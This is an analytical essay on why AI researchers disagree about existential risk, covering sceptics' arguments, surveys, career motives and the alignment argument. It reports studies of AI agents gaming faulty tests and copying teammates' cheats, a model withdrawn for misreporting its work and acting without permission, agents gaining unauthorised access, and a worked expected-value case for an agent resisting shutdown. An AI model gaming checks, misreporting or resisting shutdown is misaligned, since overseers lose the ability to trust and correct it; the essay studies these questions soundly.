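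These limits lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow and focus on how people deploy them. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving the alignment problem. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

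*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that it will be easy to control. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Events in 2026 gave its side a good argument, that slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. The guide places AI's risks in deployment, not development, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better controls would have prevented the break-in, though slow adoption by hospitals and airlines would not have.

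They also made checkable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critical essay *ai is not normal technology* treats some of their predictions on these two subjects as already false and others as soon to be false. On forecasting, "soon" seems fairer, since in August 2026 de Neufville judged the best AI forecasters to be close to human performance but not clearly beyond it.

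Narayanan and Kapoor now put more emphasis on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they said they hardly discussed it because outside bottlenecks would remain. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. In September Narayanan added that a closed loop, with AI building AI and no human bottleneck, could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

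In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They have moved towards the concerned camp on one mechanism but have not adopted that camp's conclusion, because they still expect institutions to slow AI's effects.

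### Thorstad on rapid self-improvement

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that progress stalls when any one input runs short, and that it eventually runs into physical limits.

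Growing difficulty prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows fast enough. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of the work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, progress speeds up. The first doubling might take a year, the second nine months and the third less than seven, and any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18, 27 months and so on, and progress slows down.

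The chip figures don't prove Thorstad right. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about 21 doublings of chip density is an increase of only about 15 per cent per doubling. In this simple model, progress would slow only if that figure exceeded 100 per cent. But Thorstad also argues that doubling a computer's power much less than doubles its intelligence. If each doubling of chip density made research less than 15 per cent faster, progress would slow.

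There is now some direct evidence that AI can speed up AI research. Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) cites a METR assessment that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI probably accounts for most of this acceleration. This doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing, which is the claim Thorstad denies.

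Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck even where AI does much of the work. AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers, because people do the parts of the job that nobody can specify as a task.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, grants that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction but considers this extremely unlikely. It argues that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. That would change only if machines ran the mines, factories, power plants and shipping, and people could intervene at each step towards such an economy.

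Some well-informed sceptics object to making extinction by AI a global priority, though not to all research on it. They compare it to a large asteroid strike, a risk that receives little money because it is improbable, even though such strikes have happened before. They also argue against trying to tackle every risk at once, because governments can pass only so many laws, academics can study only so many problems, and remedies can conflict. For example, restricting the release of AI models might make an uncontrolled AI less likely, but it could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

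The checkpoints protect people only if people stop at them, and companies would profit from automating each step. The argument about priorities is also much less persuasive to anyone who doesn't already think extinction is very unlikely. Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. But even without any infinite loss, a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

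Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms in survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about present ones. Legislators' attention may work differently because they have fixed timetables and budgets.

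### How much should a theoretical argument count?

Many informed sceptics distrust the kind of reasoning that leads to alarm, as well as particular steps in it. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, describes a "default scepticism". Changes as large and fast as those that superintelligence would supposedly bring almost never happen, so predicting them requires unusually strong evidence. Long arguments are also more likely to fail, because every step has to hold. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 33 per cent. If each is 50 per cent likely, the chance is 3 per cent.

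Multiplying probabilities in this way can mislead, because the steps may not be independent and several routes may lead to the same disaster. A forecast that life will continue much as before also depends on several things going right. Base rates are hard to apply because someone has to decide which past cases count. No technology has caused human extinction, which is reassuring if AI is like earlier technologies. If AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species, the way humans have treated other animals is a more worrying precedent.

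Two people can also agree on the base rate but disagree about how much an argument should raise their estimate. Suppose both begin with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. One thinks a persuasive argument is five times as likely to turn up if the danger is real than if it isn't, and so raises the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. The other thinks it is a hundred times as likely, and raises the estimate to about 9 per cent.

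Experts have been wrong both in dismissing new technologies and in predicting disasters. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the same year. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which did not happen.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that disagreement among experts about basic principles is less reassuring in AI than in other fields. A field whose experts still argue about such principles usually can't produce anything very dangerous. Physicists who disagreed about the nature of matter, for example, were nowhere near a nuclear bomb, because building one required detailed understanding. AI developers, however, can train more capable systems without such understanding.

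Caution in forecasting also differs from caution in deciding what to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume few cars will cross, while the engineer designing it should assume many more vehicles than expected, all of them heavy. A sceptic can likewise expect AI to change society slowly and still want protection in case it doesn't. Williams thinks sceptics have no conclusive argument, and that this should matter a great deal in collective decisions.

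### What opponents disagree about

In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues looked for where opposing arguments diverge. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final choice. Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

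The models sorted premises into five types: forecasts, causal claims, current or past facts, values and definitions. LeCun's statement that superintelligence will emerge gradually is a forecast, while his claim that gradual development lets engineers add guardrails is causal. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers and classified 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. For each contradictory pair, they looked for incompatible premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

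| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The figures for definitions are the totals minus the other four categories. Speakers stated facts more often than anything else but disagreed about them relatively little. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy differed on seven points, but only three were roots: whether capability will grow gradually, whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures applies when a failure is permanent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. *If Anyone Builds It* says that unworried scientists dismiss the danger "without articulating much in the way of counterargument",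 but LeCun gave fifteen premises.

The sample comes from a single podcast, whose guests are mostly prominent people who talk about technology for a living and may reason differently in private. Language models did nearly all the analysis, including supplying premises that speakers left unstated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries written by language models, and they did not check the comparison of opponents.

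Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disputes about method. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about existential risk are untestable and so aren't science. They classify this as partly a dispute about facts and partly one about definitions, so their table can't show how much of the disagreement is about theoretical argument and base rates.

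### Which sceptics could lack information?

The low share of factual disagreements is weaker evidence against the deficit explanation than it seems. The models recorded a disagreement only when two speakers made incompatible claims about the same thing. A guest who had never heard of instrumental convergence would not mention it, so the models would record no disagreement about it. Ignorance could also explain some disagreements about causes, since the alignment argument is largely about what causes AI systems to pursue the wrong goals.

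The writings of individual sceptics are more informative. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had debated the *AI 2027* team and taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with critics. They already knew the argument about self-improvement by then, so learning of it can't explain why they took it more seriously in 2026. LeCun and Thorstad have also answered the arguments in detail. All four could be wrong, but they would learn little from a short explanation of the alignment problem.

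Jordan is a less clear case. He knows machine learning extremely well, but in Cerf's interview he attacks Hinton's idea that people could copy the brain in silicon and combine what the copies learn, and does not discuss the argument about misaligned goals. He may know that argument and think it doesn't deserve a reply, or he may never have studied it.

The deficit explanation is most plausible for the many researchers who have published no view on AI risk. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew almost nothing about instrumental convergence. Nobody knows how many sceptics are like them and how many, like LeCun, know the arguments and reject them. A researcher could find out by asking sceptics to state the case for AI risk and asking its defenders to judge whether each statement is accurate.

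## Do careers, motives and professional culture play a part?

Professional culture has probably made many AI researchers slower to take AI risk seriously, and several of them describe this from experience. It is much harder to show that money or status determines what they believe. Researchers who worry about AI risk also have careers, funders and friends that give them reasons to hold their views, so pointing out a motive does little to show who is right.

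### A field wary of big promises

AI researcher David Krueger (*Facing AI extinction*, New Scientist, April 2023) thinks his colleagues are calm about AI risk mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons. By 2012 the field had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders revived the concern, researchers were quick to call it science fiction. Yampolskiy suspects that many researchers have a "Terminator-aversion", and that sensational media coverage leads them to link any mention of AI risk with Hollywood.

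Krueger knew some of the arguments for AI risk before 2012 but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. If many people reason this way, a field can stay calm even though few of its members have examined the arguments. Newcomers take their older colleagues' calm as evidence and stay calm themselves, which reassures the next newcomers. Alarm could spread the same way in a group of worried people.

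Interviews support part of Krueger's account. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) records what 25 researchers said in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Staff at leading AI companies said they discussed the subject regularly and their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture of scepticism. One professor said that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said people who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

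These interviews are better evidence of pressure not to discuss the subject than of disbelief. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample is also small and unusual. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. One team member had already argued publicly that the causes were cultural.

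Past hype is a reason for doubt as well as a cultural influence. Someone who had watched several predictions of human-level AI fail was right to discount the next one. A former employee of an AI company described learning the opposite lesson, because people inside the companies remember earlier objections that "just turned out to be false". Both groups are generalising from experience, but wariness becomes a bias when people keep it after the record has changed.

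### One student's conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety while studying in Tübingen, Germany. Most were doctoral students, and the conversations ranged from brief chats beside a poster to invited talks. His account, *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), gives his own impressions rather than measurements.

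Most people were more open than Hobbhahn had expected. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors and some of those were intrigued. Hobbhahn suggests three explanations. Senior academics owe most of their status to their present field, so they have a strong motive to stay in it. They may not have been inclined to defer to a student. They had also worked with machine learning for years and had usually seen AI fall far short of what was promised.

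The 2023 survey of AI researchers is a rough check on the first and third explanations. If status made people dismissive, heavily cited researchers should have been less concerned than others, but they gave much the same answers. Researchers with twenty or more years in the field were somewhat less concerned. This is more consistent with long experience of hype than with status, although older and younger researchers may differ in other ways.

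Hobbhahn had the most success when opening with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling or interpreting AI systems. In one simple version, Hobbhahn pointed out how fast language models were improving, then asked what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or controlled them. People took Hobbhahn less seriously when the conversation began with extinction. They also responded better to an explanation of why some researchers worry than to an attempt to change their minds, and they took papers more seriously than blog posts.

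Even people who agreed the problem was important rarely changed what they worked on. They knew safety research might be hard to publish and that other academics might not respect it. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work. In these conversations, career incentives affected what people did more visibly than what they believed, so someone who works on something else is not necessarily a sceptic.

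### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio gives a more personal account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about AI risk and understood its argument intellectually, but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

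Bengio found this painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He thinks people naturally push such thoughts away or look for reassuring arguments. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he gave emotion an even larger role, saying he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

Bengio's story counts against the simplest deficit explanation, since a book about the argument had not changed his course. But he also lacked important information about how soon human-level AI might arrive, and he changed his mind soon after getting evidence about it. The evidence and the emotion came at about the same time, so even he can't know how much each contributed. He is also describing a view he has abandoned, and people see bias more easily in views they no longer hold.

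A threat to self-image can't explain the whole disagreement, because Bengio and Hinton had as much reputation at stake as LeCun and still became worried. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he and LeCun are friends who have debated the subject many times.

A larger survey gives mixed evidence on whether researchers avoid blame. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of those who answered mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use of AI, which places the problem with its users rather than its makers. But two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, which would be surprising if researchers were trying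 to avoid blame.

Only 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues use the first figure to counter the prominence of existential risk in public debate. But the figure covers only researchers' main worry and doesn't measure how many are sceptical of the risk.

### Does money explain it?

Yampolskiy argues that researchers struggle to accept that AI is dangerous when their pay and prospects depend on building it. If so, industry researchers should be less worried than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues did find that company researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4), even though hype helps their employers raise money. The two groups gave the same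 median estimate for the chance of extinction in the 2023 survey, and in the 2025 interviews company staff took the risks of automated AI research more seriously than academics did.

These comparisons can't rule out a financial bias. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the leading companies. If those people arrive more worried than average and their pay then makes them less worried, the two effects could cancel out.

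Financial interests can also lead people either to dismiss AI risk or to emphasize it. A company might play down the dangers of AI to avoid regulation, or play up its power to attract investors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. We therefore can't predict from financial interests whether someone will be calm or alarmed about AI.

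The article also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. This is one person's testimony, but an investigator could check it by comparing the papers that staff submitted for approval with the ones the company released. A double standard like this would make a company's publications less reliable as evidence, but it would not show that its staff privately think differently from what the company publishes.

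### The concerned have motives too

The main sociological study of AI safety researchers is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). It describes a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism and related movements. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study's account of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that safety researchers publish evidence in a form outsiders can check.

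Much of the money comes from a small group of donors. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. METR, whose evaluations both camps cite, has hired people from AI companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises this network.

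Yampolskiy acknowledges that safety researchers have a similar interest, since they benefit when the field of AI safety flourishes. People who have organised their careers and friendships around a danger would also have a lot to lose by deciding that it was small.

Most safety researchers could be worried about AI risk simply because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the argument for AI risk and 100 find it persuasive. If half of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest go into safety work, the field gains 50 people who are worried and nine who are not. About 85 per cent of these safety researchers would be worried, compared with 10 per cent of everyone who studied the argument.

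Selection can also affect studies that don't set out to recruit safety researchers. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. The first group may have become more worried by thinking about the question, or may have thought about it because they were already worried.

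### How to show that a motive distorts a judgement

To show that a motive matters, someone has to find the mistake it caused. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives an example from the 1970s, when several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives. But when he studied the videos he had recorded of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. His careful methods led him to the right result even though he had wanted the opposite one.

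Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals. They say this research relies on anecdotes and lacks proper control conditions, and they warn that worried researchers may read too much into what models do. They want better methods because they think the risk should be taken seriously. Readers can check their criticism against each study, which is harder to do with a general complaint that safety researchers want to find danger. The criticism applies less easily to the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents affected real people and organisations.

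The same standard should apply to sceptics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out to reconstruct and evaluate the arguments that sceptics make in the popular media. This is a better way to find mistakes in those arguments than guessing at the sceptics' motives. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to look for biases behind their own certainty.

### Is scepticism a form of science denial?

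Yampolskiy compares scepticism about AI risk with climate change denial, and the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies that gave the public false assurances. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. The comparison is a useful reminder that an industry may be a poor judge of its own products, but it has serious weaknesses.

AI researchers have no consensus comparable to the one on climate change, and their estimates of the risk vary enormously. Yampolskiy himself writes that the safety field began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. When sceptics cite that majority, he replies that a vote can't settle scientific facts. He is right, but the same point weakens his own appeal to consensus. His examples of mistaken majorities, such as the geologists who rejected continental drift, suggest that AI safety is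 a young field challenging established opinion rather than a settled science facing deniers.

The evidence is also different. Scientists have measured global warming and counted deaths from smoking, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Yampolskiy concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He reserves "pure denialism" for rejecting the risks of existing AI, which few of the informed sceptics do. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests on opposing sides disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about current facts.

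Calling people deniers also implies something about their motives. Yampolskiy says oil companies dismissed concerns about climate change "despite knowing better". He offers no similar evidence that sceptical AI researchers privately believe in the danger, and he describes them as smart and ethical people.

His argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the comparison. He thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than critics having to show that they are dangerous. Someone who gave catastrophe only a 1 per cent chance could agree.

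## What does a short walkthrough of the alignment problem say, and where do researchers object?

The argument that AI could become dangerously misaligned has five steps. Companies will build systems far more capable than today's. They will train them by rewarding something measurable that only approximates what they want, so a system may end up pursuing something else. A capable system has a reason to stop people switching it off, whatever it pursues. The people in charge may fail to notice or correct the problem. If the system is powerful enough, the result could be severe and permanent. When 97 AI researchers heard a version of this argument in 2022, most accepted that very capable AI would come but were split over whether it would pursue the wrong goals and whether it would resist shutdown.

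### The 2022 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held these interviews in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. According to the project's website, Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers came from a random sample of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. The researchers got an unexpected email and were paid to take part, as Gates (2022) explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom and followed a rough script that left room to argue.

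Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, and if so when, and then put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn instructions like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise. The second argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people switching it off or limiting it, which would also be dangerous.

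The answers are hard to interpret because both arguments combine a prediction with a judgement that the result is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some of them may have changed their minds, but others may have accepted that the AI chief executive would miss its target while denying that much harm would follow. The counts are also rough, because one person did most of the sorting of remarks into categories and nobody double-checked all of it.

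Most of the researchers (76 per cent) had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. This is mixed evidence for the deficit explanation. Many researchers did lack the information, and many agreed with the argument when they heard it. Of the 55 people who called it valid, 30 had not heard of alignment before. But those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

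### Will anyone build such systems?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report written at Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest version of the argument. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A chess program plans, but it represents only the board, so it isn't a system of this kind.

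In the interviews, 75 per cent of the researchers said at some point that general AI would arrive eventually, though only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Those who thought it would never arrive mostly said that they couldn't foresee it from the progress so far. That objection is much weaker now. In early 2022 the best-known language model was GPT-3, which could write passable text and a little code. Less than five years later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

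Mathematical ability alone doesn't give a system all three properties. Carlsmith allowed that companies might need only collections of narrow tools that don't plan, but he thought this fairly unlikely because so many useful jobs involve pursuing an objective over many steps. The AI agents that companies sold in 2026 fit his expectation.

### Rewarding a stand-in for what people want

Suppose developers want a model to write programs that work. They can't measure that directly, so they score each program by how many of ten automatic tests it passes. One test mistakenly counts a wrong answer as correct, so a correct program passes only nine. A program can pass all ten if it includes an extra line that recognises the faulty test and returns that wrong answer. Training strengthens whatever earned the higher score, so the model learns to add the extra line. It may also learn, more generally, to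 put passing tests ahead of writing good programs.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the argument's conclusion but describes several real cases of this kind. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. A sensible reward can also produce the wrong goal. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

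Several of the researchers Gates interviewed replied that developers would design the objective well enough to avoid this. Thorstad makes the same reply in more detail. The agents in his examples were very simple, and he argues that developers of advanced AI won't have to write goals as crude formulas, because language models already understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

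However, a model can understand a rule and still break it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each contained one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests, and an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated, even though the instructions still forbade it.

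The same experiments offer some support to people who expect better design to solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Differences in training may partly explain this, but Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So a model's perfect behavior in one experiment doesn't show that its developer has solved the problem in general.

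### Will normal development solve it?

The most common type of objection in the interviews was that researchers would solve alignment problems in the ordinary course of building AI. This category covered a wide range of remarks, but the basic idea is reasonable. Customers don't want a model that misleads them, so companies have a strong incentive to fix one that does.

OpenAI had that incentive in 2026 and still produced a model that was less aligned than the one before. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes GPT-6.1 Astra as better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more willing to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even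 when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release.

This case counts against the idea that alignment improves automatically as models become more capable. It doesn't refute the broader objection, since noticing a bad model and withdrawing it is also part of normal development. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer. If its next few models are more capable and more honest, that will support the objection, at least for faults that a company can see.

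Other researchers told Gates that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. They are right, and a careful version of the argument is consistent with this. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned under common definitions. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking only whether a system would seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters.

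A related objection was that people are misaligned with one another too, so an AI with imperfect goals would be no worse than a person with them. But people differ, while a company can run thousands of copies of one model that all share its faults. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. People also copy rule-breaking, so AI agents may differ from people only in degree. The cheating also didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

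### Why a capable system might resist shutdown

According to the argument about shutdown, an AI could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 points and gets nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. It can expect 70 points if it does nothing, but 95 if it can guarantee that it stays on by giving up 5 points. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting paper clips.

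The answer changes if resistance might fail. Suppose an attempt to prevent the shutdown works half the time, and a failed attempt always gets the agent switched off. Resisting then earns 45 points on average, so the agent does better to leave the switch alone. Resisting is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. A weak system might accept shutdown for the same reason a strong one would resist it, which is to earn more points, so obedience in today's systems is limited evidence about future ones.

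The sum also assumes that the agent cares about nothing but its task. If the agent were also reluctant to disobey people, and this took 30 points off the value of resisting, resisting would be worth 65 points and the agent would accept the risk of shutdown. Researchers who rejected this step often said that developers would choose the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) so that no incentive to resist arose. In effect, they expected training to produce enough reluctance to keep the agent from resisting.

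Thorstad thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence confuse three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third implies catastrophe, but he thinks the usual arguments support little more than the first. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He finds the same gap in attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power.

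He is right that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. A defender of the argument can reply that the reluctance has to come from training, the process that taught the agents in the earlier examples to want the wrong things. The reluctance also has to be strong enough for the stakes. If the task were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, an agent with the same 30-point reluctance would get 700 points for doing nothing and 965 for resisting. The shutdown argument therefore depends heavily on how reliably training can instil values that hold when a system has much to gain by ignoring them.

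There is little evidence of this from real systems. Vaid's agents cheated on tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions, but neither case involved an AI trying to stay switched on. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer because they gained unauthorised access, but that is still far from seeking lasting control over people.

### Would anyone notice in time?

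Many of the researchers expected testing to catch misaligned systems before release, or people and other AI systems to monitor them afterwards. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for the first expectation. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it had held the model back over safety. The tests found the problem, and the company gave up a release because of it. But catching one fault is little evidence of how many others the tests miss, particularly in a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

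The experiments with teams of agents show that an ordinary test of one agent at a time could miss how often agents cheat in a team. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when tested alone. Vaid also put agents using the same model in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among agents that could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that could see only honest work.

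Watching the agents didn't entirely solve the problem either. When Vaid had another AI review the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

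These results support the researchers who thought AI systems could help oversee one another, as long as the oversight comes early. But the results are limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem. A system trying to escape control would have more reason to hide its actions than an agent trying to pass a faulty test. Carlsmith suggests that such a system might behave well long after its release, because open resistance would not yet be worth the risk.

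If overseers did notice a problem, they would still have to act on it. Nielsen doubts the common claim that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. He compares this to turning off Facebook or X, which would be difficult even if they did more harm than good, because society depends on them and powerful people benefit from them. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he expects smaller failures to come first and lead to recalls, new laws or even bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He worries more that safe systems will cost more or do less than risky ones, so that careful companies lose out to careless ones.

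### Multiplying the steps

Misaligned AI would differ from most industrial accidents because it could work against the people trying to repair the damage. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the cleanup. An AI that tried to gain power might still fail. It would need money, computers and some control over factories or human workers, and it would have to get past defences that other AI systems had helped to build. Carlsmith therefore treats serious damage and the loss of human control as separate premises, and estimates the probability of each of his six premises assuming all the earlier ones are true.

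| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | All true so far | Sceptic | All true so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the dangerous kind of system is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
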